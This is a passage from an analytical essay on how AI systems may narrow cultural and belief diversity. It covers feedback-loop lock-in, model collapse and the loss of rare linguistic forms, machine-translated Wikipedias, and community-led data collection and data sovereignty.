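Suppose both trust values are 0.3, which makes the product 9. After ten rounds, each person has taken 10 measurements and the group has taken 1,010. By the equations above, each person is as confident as if they had taken about 19,000, so an eleventh measurement will barely change their estimate, however accurate it is.

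Qiu and colleagues prove that below the threshold, beliefs converge on the truth, and that above it, the chance of this is zero. (As printed, the theorem refers to each person's private estimate, which always converges on the truth. The proof is about the combined belief, which is evidently what they meant.)

A false belief in this sense can be nearly true. With trust at 0.3, the group settles close to the average of its first few rounds, and because 100 people took those measurements, the final error is typically only about a tenth of the error in a single measurement. The danger is greater if the early measurements share a bias, because averaging can't remove it and better measurements come too late to correct it. A corpus that mostly records a few societies has this kind of bias.

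The threshold is also harder to reach than it looks. If the AI gives the average of its 100 users only as much weight as one person, $\lambda_1$ is 0.01, and lock-in requires $\lambda_2$ to be above 1, which means people would have to trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust tends to shrink as groups grow, noting that a poll of 5 million people may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends. They add that fact-checking, and abilities that AI gets from sources other than people, work against lock-in.

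In the model, evidence does not change the locked-in belief, but a person who stopped trusting the AI would return at once to an accurate estimate, because everyone keeps their own measurements separate from what they hear. Real people are probably worse at remembering which of their beliefs came from a chatbot.

### From a lake to a wedding

The theorem concerns false beliefs about a quantity, so applying it to values needs a further argument. A lake has a temperature whatever anyone thinks, and another person's reading is evidence of it. But an AI's preference for white wedding dresses gives a bride no evidence about what her own family should wear.

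The comparison is closer for some values. Many people think moral questions have better and worse answers, and take it seriously when everyone around them disagrees. Others want to know what their neighbours will accept. If they ask an AI that has learned from people like them, double counting could make a slight early majority look like a consensus. People would then converge on one view and stop responding to reasons against it, even if that view can't be called false. So the model should apply best where people defer to others, and worst to matters of taste or identity. Qiu and colleagues mention slavery and racism as harmful beliefs that a population could lock in, but the theorem doesn't show that this would happen.

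### People the model never learns from

Trust need not be equal. Let $\lambda_{1i}$ be the AI's trust in person $i$ and $\lambda_{2i}$ that person's trust in the AI. In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues show that lock-in then occurs if

$$\sum_i \lambda_{1i}\lambda_{2i}>1$$

provided that trust changes slowly and the sum stays above 1 by some fixed margin. They assume that every trust value is above zero. The following extension to people whom the AI ignores completely is not in their paper, but it uses the same equations.

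If the AI never learns from a person, $\lambda_{1i}$ is 0 and that person adds nothing to the sum. But if the person trusts the AI, they still take on its belief, with all its exaggerated confidence. Suppose that an AI has 100 users and learns from only 20 of them, and that all the other trust values are 0.3. The sum is

$$20\times0.3\times0.3=1.8$$

so the AI and the 20 lock in a belief. The other 80 follow. After ten rounds, their own measurements have 9% of the weight in their beliefs, and after twenty, less than 1%. Now suppose that these 80 live by a different, warmer lake. They would become certain that it was as cold as the first one, although they measured it themselves in every round.

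Learning from all 100 users would raise the sum from 1.8 to 9. Better representation would therefore let the 80 influence the locked belief, but it would also speed up the lock-in. A biased model can also harm a society without any lock-in. If the AI learned from only 5 users, the sum would be 0.45, yet the AI's estimate would still end up with about 58% of the weight in everyone else's beliefs.

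### A hundred simulated agents

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in words instead of numbers. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum. It also played an authority that could see their opinions. In each round, the simulated people consulted the authority and then restated their views. The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations, and whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier.

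A larger model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On Ginsburg, the agents started divided between the two ends of the scale, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. Opinion on every topic ended near 0.1 or 0.9, and the result held across eight runs.

The instructions probably contributed to this. The authority had to pick one of the existing opinions, and the agents were told that the authority was an expert. The agents also had to take an unambiguous stance and could not call the issue complex, which makes it hard to stay in the middle. In addition, 100 copies of one model share the same leanings and might drift together even without the loop. Showing that the loop is responsible would require a comparison with an authority that learns nothing from the agents.

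### A year of real conversations

The evidence from real people comes from WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year through a free website. Qiu and colleagues removed conversations that looked automated and used software to list the concepts in the rest. They arranged about 5.4 million concepts in a tree, with general concepts near the root and specific ones at the tips. The conversations are diverse if the branches of two randomly chosen concepts usually meet only near the root. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

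| Test on these concepts in users' messages | Change in diversity |
|---|---|
| Trend over the year, GPT-4 | Fell |
| Trend over the year, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Rose |
| Trend after each of three switches to a new version | Turned downward each time |
| Effect of each new version on the heaviest users | Downward, but not significant (p = 0.07) |

The rise in diversity among GPT-3.5 users was statistically significant, and the idea that chatbots simply narrow people's thinking can't explain it. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have been discovering new uses for the models. But when they included all concepts, diversity fell for both models.

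The version switches are the main evidence for a loop, because gradual changes in who uses a website shouldn't suddenly bend the trend on those dates. But the bend for the last GPT-3.5 version was significant on only some measures, and on one measure the trend turned slightly upward. Among the heaviest users, all six measures pointed downward, two of them significantly. Qiu and colleagues call the results early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

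An analysis can also find a break in a trend when none occurred. Liu and Shu simulated a forum in which comments got shorter for two years and then stayed the same length, with no change in what people discussed. A standard analysis still found a significant break at December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, in 55% of runs with one language model. Qiu and colleagues avoided this error by counting concepts instead of comparing whole texts, but a new version of a chatbot can change what people use it for in many other ways. When Liu and Shu corrected for length in 6 million real Reddit comments, they found that American conservatives and liberals grew more alike between 2019 and 2022, and that this convergence stopped before ChatGPT appeared.

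Another difficulty is that WildChat records what people asked about. Someone who starts using a chatbot mainly for tax questions will mention fewer moral and political ideas without having changed their values. A year is also too short to show that alternatives have vanished or that a belief withstands pressure. Qiu and colleagues propose a better test, a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen users. Researchers could then follow these users and a control group to see whether the two groups' beliefs still differ after the extension is switched off.

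## What happens when models learn from machine-written text

Model output can shape later training data without changing anyone's beliefs, because models write web pages, crawlers collect the pages, and developers train new models on them. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that machines had generated roughly 30% of the internet's content by 2025.

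Model collapse is a loss of quality or variety in models trained on the output of earlier models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) distinguish an early stage, when a model loses information about rare material, from a late stage, when its output hardly resembles the original data. The early stage matters more for under-represented societies, because a model could lose information about their customs and still write fluently about everything else.

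### Why rare forms disappear first

Imagine a perfect model that reproduces the exact proportions of whatever it learned from. One form, perhaps a word or a wedding custom, occurs in 0.1% of the original documents. A developer trains the model on 1,000 documents drawn at random. The chance that none of them contains the form is

$$(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx0.37$$

If a linguistic form is missing from a model's training sample, the model gives it a probability of zero and never writes it. If the next model learns only from this model's output, the form cannot return. If the form instead happens to appear twice in a sample of 1,000, its share becomes 0.2%, and the next generation starts from there. Over generations, the share drifts at random until it reaches 0 or 100%.

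Random sampling favours no form, so a form's share, averaged over many repetitions of the process, stays at its starting value, $p$. Each repetition ends with the share at 0 or 100%, so a fraction $p$ of them must end at 100% to give that average. The form therefore eventually disappears with probability $1-p$.

The following figures are for models that each learn from 1,000 documents by the previous one:

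| Original share | Missing after one generation | Missing after ten | Missing eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Practically never | Under 0.1% | 95% |
| 1% | Under 0.01% | 18% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 98% | 99.99% |

Even fairly common forms usually disappear in the end, but rare ones go much sooner.

An average across many chains of models can completely hide the loss of a rare form. If a form starts with a 0.1% share in each of 1,000 separate chains, its average share would stay at about 0.1%, even though around 999 chains would have lost it and one would contain nothing else. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore recommends judging collapse by what happens in a single chain, because training many is too expensive.

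Real corpora are much larger than 1,000 documents, so they are much less likely to miss a given form. If a form appears in a fraction $p$ of documents, the chance that a sample of $D$ documents misses it is about $e^{-Dp}$, where $Dp$ is the expected number of copies. A form found in 0.1% of documents has 1,000 expected copies in a million documents and will practically never be missing. A form with only one expected copy still has about a 37% chance of being missing, however large the corpus.

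### What keeping the original documents changes

Suppose the developer instead keeps the 1,000 original documents and adds 1,000 machine-written ones in each generation. One original contains the rare form, and the first new batch doesn't contain it. The form now appears in 0.05% of the documents, and the next batch has a 39% chance of including it.

Random drift also slows down, because each batch is a smaller part of a growing pile. If $n$ is the size of a batch, the variance of a form's share can never exceed

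$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\frac1{16}+\dots\right)\approx1.64\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

If red wedding dresses have a 5% share, the standard error starts at 0.69 percentage points and never exceeds 0.88, however many generations follow. If each generation instead replaces the last, red eventually disappears in 95% of cases.

This reassuring result depends on the software sampling in proportion to the model's probabilities. If it always picks the most likely word, every new description has a white dress, and after nine batches red's share of the pile has fallen from 5% to 0.5%. A model trained on the whole pile would then mention red only one time in 200, though a developer could reverse the loss by giving more weight to the 50 original descriptions, which are still in the pile.

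### The early experiments

Shumailov and colleagues tested collapse on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles cut into blocks of 64 tokens. The model then wrote a 64-token continuation for every block, and the next model learned from these continuations. In one version, the researchers discarded the original articles after the first generation. In the other, they mixed in a random 10% of the originals for each new model.

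Later models trained without the original data became noticeably worse at predicting real articles, though they still learned part of the task. With 10% of the original data, the decline was minor. A larger share of the later models' text consisted of sequences to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but they also made errors that the first model would never have made. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

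The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of random sampling, because the model generated its continuations with beam search, which looks for highly probable sequences and would have removed rare forms even with unlimited data. OPT-125m is also tiny by current standards. A larger model might not be safer, though, since *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites several studies in which larger models and datasets made collapse worse.

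Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, studied which groups are harmed most when models learn from other models' output. They built chains of image generators and classifiers in which each model learned at least partly from its predecessor's pictures or labels. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, accuracy fell by 15% and the minority group disappeared entirely. In that test, both flawed pictures and flawed labels passed from one model to the next, so the result doesn't show how much damage either would have done alone.

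In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) found that bias can grow before a model visibly deteriorates. They trained a small Qwen model on 27,752 English biographies, with equal numbers from each of 28 occupations. They had it write new biographies for the next round of training, either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a real one or by imitating three examples. In each round, they either trained the latest model further or started afresh, using the latest model only to write the biographies.

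They measured how unequally the model recognised men's and women's occupations (0 would be perfectly equal), and tracked its general knowledge with a multiple-choice test called MMLU:

| How the model wrote and learned | Gender gap at start | Highest gap | Gap after five rounds | MMLU after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued real openings, same model | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32% |
| Imitated examples, same model | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 | 25% |
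| Continued real openings, fresh model | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39% |
| Imitated examples, fresh model | 13.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37% |

After a single round, the gender gap had grown by 3 to 4 points in all four versions, while the MMLU score had fallen by less than 2 points from its starting value of 42%. The gap grew even though about half of the text in the continued biographies was still human-written.

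Proskurina and colleagues also stress that perplexity improved as bias grew. But they measured it on each round's own training text, which was mostly becoming more predictable, so the improvement doesn't mean that the model was getting better at predicting what people write. The gap jumped by 3 or 4 points between some later rounds, so its exact size at any one point isn't reliable. In the second version, the gap had nearly returned to its starting value by the time MMLU reached 25%, but that isn't much of a recovery, because 25% is the score expected from guessing.

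### Does the danger depend on deleting the internet?

The best-known reply to these warnings is Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues' *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025). They read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some concern a model's average error on real data, others the disappearance of rare data, and one the declining benefit of adding more data. Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same result counts as collapse. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled within five generations and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse, while another team took the levelling off as evidence that collapse had been avoided.

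Their main objection is that the worst results assume developers discard all earlier data after training each model and use only the newest model's output, when in practice the earlier data remains available. When machine-written text accumulates alongside human text, theory and experiments indicate that average error stays within bounds, even if the human share keeps shrinking. If developers train on only a sample of the accumulated text, error seems to stabilise, but nobody had proved that it must.

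*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a much more pessimistic theoretical result, a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. The result must depend heavily on the proof's assumptions, since developers such as the K2 Team now use far more synthetic text than that and models keep improving. However, developers select this text deliberately, while a crawler collects whatever people have posted.

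Schaeffer and colleagues also calculate how long total collapse would take if each generation did replace the last. The expected number of generations is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. For a choice between two options, the standard formula is

$$\text{generations}\approx2DH,\qquad H=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

With 1,000 documents and a 95-to-5 split between white and red dresses, $H$ is 0.199 and one colour takes over after about 400 generations on average. With as much text as the web contains, humanity could, by one estimate, train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

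But rare forms can disappear long before total collapse, and average error barely changes when they do. If a form makes up 0.1% of the data and a model cuts its probability to one in a million, average error rises by only about 0.006. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this, predicting that average performance will hold up but that models will lose some rare data, often harming particular groups. They regard how much will be lost, and how quickly, as open questions. On this loss of rare data, the kind of collapse that matters most for representation, they are closer to the people they criticise than their title suggests.

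### Why small communities may be hit first

Jarvis and colleagues argue that communities with little data or money will suffer from collapse first and most severely. These communities' languages and customs are already rare in combined datasets, and machine-written text can more easily outnumber a small stock of human writing. More human writing would help, but Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that paying people for the text in a training corpus would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model.

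They also expect machine-written text to spread unevenly. The amount of human writing online depends on wealth, schooling and internet access, whereas almost anyone with a phone can generate text, so the amount of generated text may come to follow population more closely. Suppose two communities have 10 million people each. The first has 10 million human-written pages and the second has 100,000. If each then publishes a million generated pages, those will make up 9% of the first community's pages and 91% of the second's.

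The poorer community could refuse to publish generated text, but it would pay for that in visibility:

| | Poorer community's share of all pages | Machine-written share of its pages |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone generates text | 1.0% | 0% |
| Only the richer community generates text | 0.9% | 0% |
| Both generate text | 9.1% | 91% |

Jarvis and colleagues describe this as pressure on communities to "poison their data" to remain visible in combined datasets. These communities may also need generative tools to compete economically. The pressure is plausible, but the generated text makes a community's language more visible, not necessarily its customs. If the model that writes the pages learned about weddings mainly from English text, the poorer community's nine-fold gain could be largely descriptions of white-dress weddings in its own language.

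The argument depends on generated text being spread unevenly across languages. Jarvis and colleagues concede that if the proportion were the same in every language, collapse might at first be worse for languages with plenty of data.

Corpora for small languages can contain a lot of machine-written text. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a filtered version of Common Crawl that covers 101 languages. At least 29.8% of the documents appeared to be machine translations, mostly recognisable because their web addresses belonged to sites with many automatically translated versions. Another 21.9% were in Hebrew, which uses the same alphabet. Without the Hebrew, the apparent share of machine translations rises to at least 38%. The original mC4 dates from 2020, so the problem is older than ChatGPT. Confirming that small languages are worse off would require the same count for English.

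Jarvis and colleagues' own experiment is preliminary, as they acknowledge. They used GPT-2, a model from 2019, to measure the perplexity of sentences in several Latin-alphabet languages. Indonesian and Albanian scored higher than English and French, which they take as a sign that the first two are nearer the edge of the model's distribution. When they added generated sentences, the scores fell and began to overlap, and those for Swedish and Polish shifted most.

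This test provides weak support for the argument. OpenAI trained GPT-2 almost entirely on English, so its perplexity partly measures how much a language resembles English. Swedish and Polish also both have plenty of text available. The test, as described, added generated sentences to the measured sets without training a new model on them. The paper also reports its sentence counts inconsistently, giving 15,000 original and 5,000 generated in one place, and 16,000 and 2,000 in another.

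Their answer to Schaeffer and colleagues is stronger because it doesn't depend on the experiment. The estimate of trillions of models assumes an enormous stock of human text, which many languages lack. Schaeffer and colleagues note that leading developers hold large collections from before generated text became common, but these are mostly in languages that were already well recorded. In the formula $e^{-Dp}$, $Dp$ is the expected number of documents that mention a custom. If one document in a thousand mentions it, that number is a million in a language with a billion documents and one in a language with a thousand.

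Communities can restore lost forms, unlike the models in the resampling example. Jarvis and colleagues compare model collapse with experiments in which people learn an artificial language from one another in a chain. The language becomes more regular and easier to learn, but it can lose distinctions unless something reintroduces them. Speakers reintroduce them whenever they write about something the model has lost. A small community has fewer people to do this and, by this argument, more lost forms to restore.

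### Machine-translated Wikipedias

Wikipedia is an example from outside the laboratory. It has editions in over 340 languages, and for many small languages it is an important source of training text. According to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025), volunteers working on four African languages estimated that 40–60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. Feedbagel's *AI and Machine Translation Create Error-Ridden Wikipedia Articles in Vulnerable Languages* summarizes the same reporting and quotes an account that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had published virtually every article in the Greenlandic edition.

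People fear a loop in which a translation program makes mistakes in Greenlandic, someone posts its output, and the next program learns the mistakes as correct. Each step is plausible, and the reporting documents the first two. It does not measure how much worse the resulting models became, and the African figures are volunteers' estimates. The damage would also differ from the loss of rare forms through random sampling, because the language would gain new errors as well as lose old forms.

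Better translation would fix the grammar but not change which subjects are covered. Taylor (2026), in *Cross-language differences in scholarly citation across 36 multilingual Wikipedias*, examined more than 5.4 million research articles that Wikipedia editions cite. Editions in other languages cite 2.3 million that the English edition doesn't. An edition translated from English would have none of those references, and it would represent its language well but the people who write in that language poorly.

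Machine translation does have benefits, since speakers can publish more by correcting a draft than by starting from nothing. The University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* describes MinT, a Wikipedia translation service that supports more than 70 languages other services don't. But 27 of those languages have no Wikipedia yet, so their first editions could begin as machine translations, with few editors to check them.

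Larger communities can check more. Holwerda (2026), in *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia*, quotes a report that editors restricted several contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI, after finding invented content in the translations. Wikipedia also keeps every version of every article, with its date and the account that posted it, so editors who later find a bad translation can restore the earlier text. A web crawl keeps no such history, and Jarvis and colleagues warn that automatic detectors may mistake unusual human writing for a machine's. A developer who used a detector to clean web data in a small language could delete the few pages that its speakers wrote.

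## Building data with the communities that are missing

If a corpus has few pages by a language's own speakers, the people building it can ask those speakers for more. Web crawlers only collect what people have already posted. The alternative is curation, which means deciding in advance what a corpus should contain and then looking for it.

### Collecting as archivists do

Jo and Gebru (2020) make the best-known case for curation in *Lessons from Archives*. Developers usually gather whatever data are easiest to get and consider the gaps later. Many archives instead start by publishing a mission statement that defines which subjects and people the collection exists to document. Staff then have a reason to look for material to fill the gaps they find, and outsiders can hold the archive to its stated aim.

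Jo and Gebru also want communities to collect and describe their own records, and small institutions to share the cost through consortia. Collectors would keep process records, which list what they added or rejected. Jo and Gebru accept that all this is expensive. Archives are also far smaller than the datasets behind modern models.

Bender and colleagues turned this into a rule that developers should budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much data as they can document within that budget. Otherwise developers run up "documentation debt", meaning a dataset that is undocumented and too large to document afterwards.

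Taken literally, the rule would end web-scale training. Spending one minute on each of the 2.1 billion pages in Common Crawl's February 2026 archive would take 35 million hours, or a year's work for about 17,500 people. Documenting websites instead of pages is much more practical. At an hour per site, one person could cover the 3,100 or so domains that supplied most of the open copy of GPT-2's training data in under two years. But this shortcut would cover large sites like the BBC and miss small ones like a village newsletter, which is the kind of source that an audit of representation most needs to find.

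### Which proposals developers have adopted

Documentation has spread furthest, at least in form. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) counted just over a million datasets on Hugging Face and found that 71% had a dataset card, the page meant to describe the dataset, including cards with nothing useful on them. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, 2024) found that 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of cards for datasets with no downloads.

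A completed dataset card can still omit the data's source, biases and limitations. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite a study of 11,682 popular datasets in which only 3.47% of the cards described the source data and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations. Without that information, a developer can't tell whose writing a dataset contains.

The companies that make the largest models disclose little about their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports "significant and systemic opacity" about training data across almost all the developers it scores. The average overall transparency score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, but the index also added new questions and companies, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test.

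Few developers have curated a corpus for a large model from the start. The most ambitious attempt was ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte corpus built in 2022 for the model BLOOM by BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers. Participants chose and documented the sources of 62% of the text, and the rest came from a filtered web crawl. But careful selection can't do much for languages with little available text, and Swahili made up about 0.02% of the corpus and Yoruba about 0.006%.

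Developers have done least about oral histories. Bender and colleagues suggested drawing inspiration from them, as movements to decolonise education already had, because colonial views dominate written sources. The Jesuit Historical Institute in Africa, an archive in Nairobi, wants to take this approach. In its *Reflections on Enhancing Access to Records through Cultural and Indigenous Intelligence*, the librarian, Philip Opiyo, argues that a grandmother's testimony about land use in the 1870s is as valid a record as a vice-chancellor's annual report. His staff are experimenting with catalogues in which communities define their own categories, because ready-made models don't recognise Luo naming patterns or Kalenjin oral genealogies. Opiyo gives no results yet, and describes unreliable electricity, a small budget and a shortage of trained staff.

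### Volunteers, paid speakers and recorded hours

Several projects have gathered new data from speakers of neglected languages. For the Aya dataset, which Sahu and colleagues found unusually rich in culture, about 3,000 volunteers from 119 countries wrote or edited roughly 204,000 prompts and answers in 65 languages, an average of about 3,100 per language. The same project released a collection of 513 million examples, most of which software had produced from templates or by translation. The human-written part makes up about one example in 2,500.

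Masakhane, whose name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu, is a network of researchers and language enthusiasts across Africa. Translators, writers and people who check translations work alongside programmers, and nobody needs formal training to join. By 2020, more than 400 participants had produced translation benchmarks for over 30 African languages. Bender and colleagues praised the project partly because its methods don't depend on collecting terabytes of data.

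Even when local people run a project, its training text may come from elsewhere. Masakhane's African participants trained many of their early translation models on JW300, a collection of magazines and other publications from the Jehovah's Witnesses, an American religious organisation. They used it because nothing else of that size existed, with text in over 300 languages. The organisation had not agreed to this use, and JW300's distributors later withdrew the collection over copyright.

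Speech projects can reach people who don't write much. Google is funding Project Vaani, which aims to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India (Pollard, 2026, *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*). In July 2024, Google announced the release of over 14,000 hours in 58 languages, from 80,000 people in 80 districts. That was about 9% of the target, with an average of about 10 minutes per person. The total has presumably grown since.

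The speakers mostly describe pictures. This captures accents and everyday vocabulary well, but it captures less about a community's customs than an oral history would. Someone who describes a photograph of a market for ten minutes will say little about how their village settles a dispute or what a bride wears.

Even the full target of 150,000 hours of speech would be small beside a web corpus. At 150 words a minute, it comes to 1.35 billion words, and the K2 Team's pretraining corpus had more than 11,000 tokens for each of those words. Such a dataset would have little influence unless developers gave it extra weight in training.

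Pay for contributors ranges from nothing to a good local wage. Aya's contributors were unpaid. Karya, an Indian non-profit that collects speech for technology companies, told Time magazine in 2023 that it paid at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage, and passed on part of the proceeds if it resold the data. If each finished hour of Project Vaani took three hours of a speaker's time, paying the speakers $5 an hour would cost $2.25 million, before transcription and field staff wages. Paying for every page in a web corpus would cost far more than training the model, according to the estimate that Jarvis and colleagues cite, but paying for just the missing data looks affordable.

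The Mozilla Data Collective, a subsidiary of the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, runs a platform where communities can share datasets on terms they set themselves. Its chief executive, E.M. Lewis-Jong, told Pollard that training on data scraped from the internet was the industry's "original sin". Communities have more say over data they share this way than over data that is scraped, but they still have to find a developer who accepts their terms when so much other text is free.

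### Sixty signatories and a five-year goal

On September 21, 2026, 60 organisations announced a joint commitment to help an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of under-represented languages use AI tools "in their own language and voice" within five years, according to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026). The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and the OpenAI Foundation, as well as Masakhane, Karya and the Mozilla Data Collective. Meta and the large Chinese developers are not on the list.

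The announcement describes plans rather than data. Members will contribute their own resources to shared datasets, benchmarks and applications, and will work out the coalition's structure and governance over the following year. Pollard reports that a secretariat will track what each member has promised and that the foundation may nudge members to fill gaps. One signatory, the Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI, 2026), wrote that scale matters only "if it's matched by follow-through" and called on developers to test their systems in languages with little data.

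| Project | Announced target | Delivered data |
|---|---|---|
| Aya | | 204,000 human-written or edited examples in 65 languages |
| Masakhane | | Translation benchmarks for over 30 languages by 2020 |
| Project Vaani | Over 150,000 hours of speech | Over 14,000 hours by July 2024 |
| Gates coalition | 3.4 billion people in five years | None at its launch |

A goal that counts people also favours large languages. If 5,000 small languages averaged 10,000 speakers each, they would have 50 million speakers in total, about 1.5% of the 3.4 billion. The coalition could ignore all of them and still come very close to its goal. Starting with the largest languages is a sensible way to help as many people as possible, but it would leave most of the world's languages no better represented than they are now.

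The goal also concerns access, which is only part of representation. A farmer who can ask about a crop disease in Hausa benefits whatever the model's values are. The foundation also warned that a model might translate a pregnant Malawian woman's statement that her waters had broken as "thrown away water", and better language data would prevent such mistakes. But a model could meet the goal and still contain very little about how Hausa speakers live.

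### Who decides how others use the data?

Data sovereignty is a community's right to decide how others collect and use data about it or from it. The most widely cited standard is the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019:

- **Collective benefit:** the community gains from the data, along with any outside researchers.
- **Authority to control:** the community's own institutions decide who may use the data and for what.
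- **Responsibility:** users answer to the community for what they do, and help it build its own skills.
- **Ethics:** people's rights and wellbeing come first throughout, including in later uses.

The alliance wrote the CARE principles to complement the older FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR covers whether a stranger can reuse a dataset, and CARE adds the question of whether that reuse is appropriate.

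In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked people to read phrases aloud on a website in te reo Māori, the Māori language. In ten days, about 2,500 people recorded some 200,000 phrases, roughly 310 hours of speech. The broadcaster used the recordings to build speech recognition for the language, and by 2024 its software transcribed te reo with a reported accuracy of 92%.

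Te Hiku kept control of the recordings. It turned down outside companies that wanted them, and wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Under the licence, Te Hiku is the data's guardian rather than its owner, and others get access for work that benefits Māori. Speakers already knew Te Hiku, which probably explains much of the speed of the collection. A foreign company offering the same website might have taken much longer to find 2,500 volunteers.

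The case is hard to copy, though, because Te Hiku had a radio audience, skilled engineers and a language with official status in a rich country. *Data colonialism and indigenous languages in AI* (2026) reviews projects for Māori, Irish, Guaraní and Inuktitut, and finds both good practice and ethical pitfalls in how governments and technology companies have handled consent and ownership.

Communities can also control an archive more easily than a model. Jo and Gebru discuss Mukurtu, a digital archive platform that grew out of work with the Warumungu community in Australia. A community can set different rules for different visitors, so that, for example, only women or only certain families may open a recording. A language model has no comparable setting. After developers train it on a restricted story, the story's influence is spread across billions of weights, and anyone with access to the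 model might obtain parts of the story. Deleting the original file does not change the model. A community that wants to keep such rules therefore has to keep its data out of general training, or train a separate model and control who uses it.

Consent is a related problem, because a woman can agree to have her voice in a dataset but the story she tells may belong to her clan. Most consent forms require only the individual's agreement, while the CARE principles require the group's. Group consent protects shared knowledge but gives power to whoever speaks for the group, and no licence can settle a disagreement between the group and one of its members. If the elders refuse, a young woman who wants to describe how her community treats its daughters may lose her chance to be recorded.

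The Gates coalition will have to face these conflicts too. In the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the signatories promise both to share data under open licences, "open to every builder", and to protect consent and data sovereignty. These promises are compatible when a community freely chooses an open licence. But open licences generally can't be withdrawn from people who already have a copy, so a community that chooses one largely gives up its authority over the data. Te Hiku's licence would not count as open by the usual definitions. The coalition does limit its promise of open data to "non-proprietary" data, which may leave room for such licences.

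### The case for staying out

Some communities may reasonably decide they are better off with no data in the corpus. Companies could sell a community's knowledge back to its members or use that knowledge to compete with local businesses. Speech recognition that helps a grandmother send messages can also help a hostile government listen to thousands of phone calls in a language few of its officers understand. Michael Sherbert, a member of the Algonquins of Pikwàkanagàn First Nation in Canada, says in Axios' *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism* that communities deliberately keep some knowledge private.

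Sherbert also explains that companies may not ask first because consulting Indigenous communities takes time and money, and American developers fear falling behind Chinese ones. In the same article, Nick Couldry, who co-wrote a book on data and colonialism, calls taking the data without asking "a deeply colonial act". The comparison has limits, since copying a recording doesn't deprive anyone of it as seizing land does. But the community can still lose control over who hears it and who makes money from it.

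A community that stays out can withhold only the data it controls. Te Hiku guarded its 310 hours, yet OpenAI's 2022 paper on its speech model Whisper lists 1,381 hours of Māori audio gathered from the internet. The real figure may be lower, because the software that sorted the audio by language sometimes got it wrong. Texts by outsiders also stay in the corpus. In the earlier example of a country with 24 documents about it, 18 of them by outsiders, a boycott by local writers would raise the outsiders' share from 75% to 100%.

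Refusing to share data protects secret ceremonies well, because no outsider has described them, but it does little to protect a community's public reputation. Refusal can also strengthen a community's bargaining position. Te Hiku's carefully labelled recordings were worth more to a developer than scraped audio, and Te Hiku could refuse to hand them over. A community can make different decisions for different material, such as publishing recipes and news, licensing its speech recordings, and keeping its ceremonies private.

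### What governments do

South Korea treats cultural data as partly the state's responsibility. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, directs the government to support the production and distribution of training data. A public agency runs AI Hub, a library of government-funded training datasets, and largely restricts downloads to Koreans. *The Data We Don't See* (Noh, 2026) recommends South Korea's approach to other countries. Noh argues that countries that fail to digitise their archives and set rules for training data let foreign companies decide which culture machines treat as normal.

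The argument is stronger than some of Noh's evidence. Noh puts South Korea's cultural exports at $13 billion in 2024 and says they surpassed semiconductor exports, but semiconductor exports were around $140 billion. The approach also needs a well-funded government and a language that most citizens share. Nigeria, with hundreds of languages, would have to decide which ones to fund first. A national programme represents what officials regard as the national culture, so it could give developers plenty of standard Korean and very little Jejueo, the endangered language of Jeju Island.

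The European Union has gone further on paper by legally requiring representative data for some systems. Article 10 of its AI Act requires datasets to be "relevant, sufficiently representative", as quoted in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025). The European Commission's *Article 10* page omits "sufficiently" from its summary, which makes the duty sound stricter than it is.

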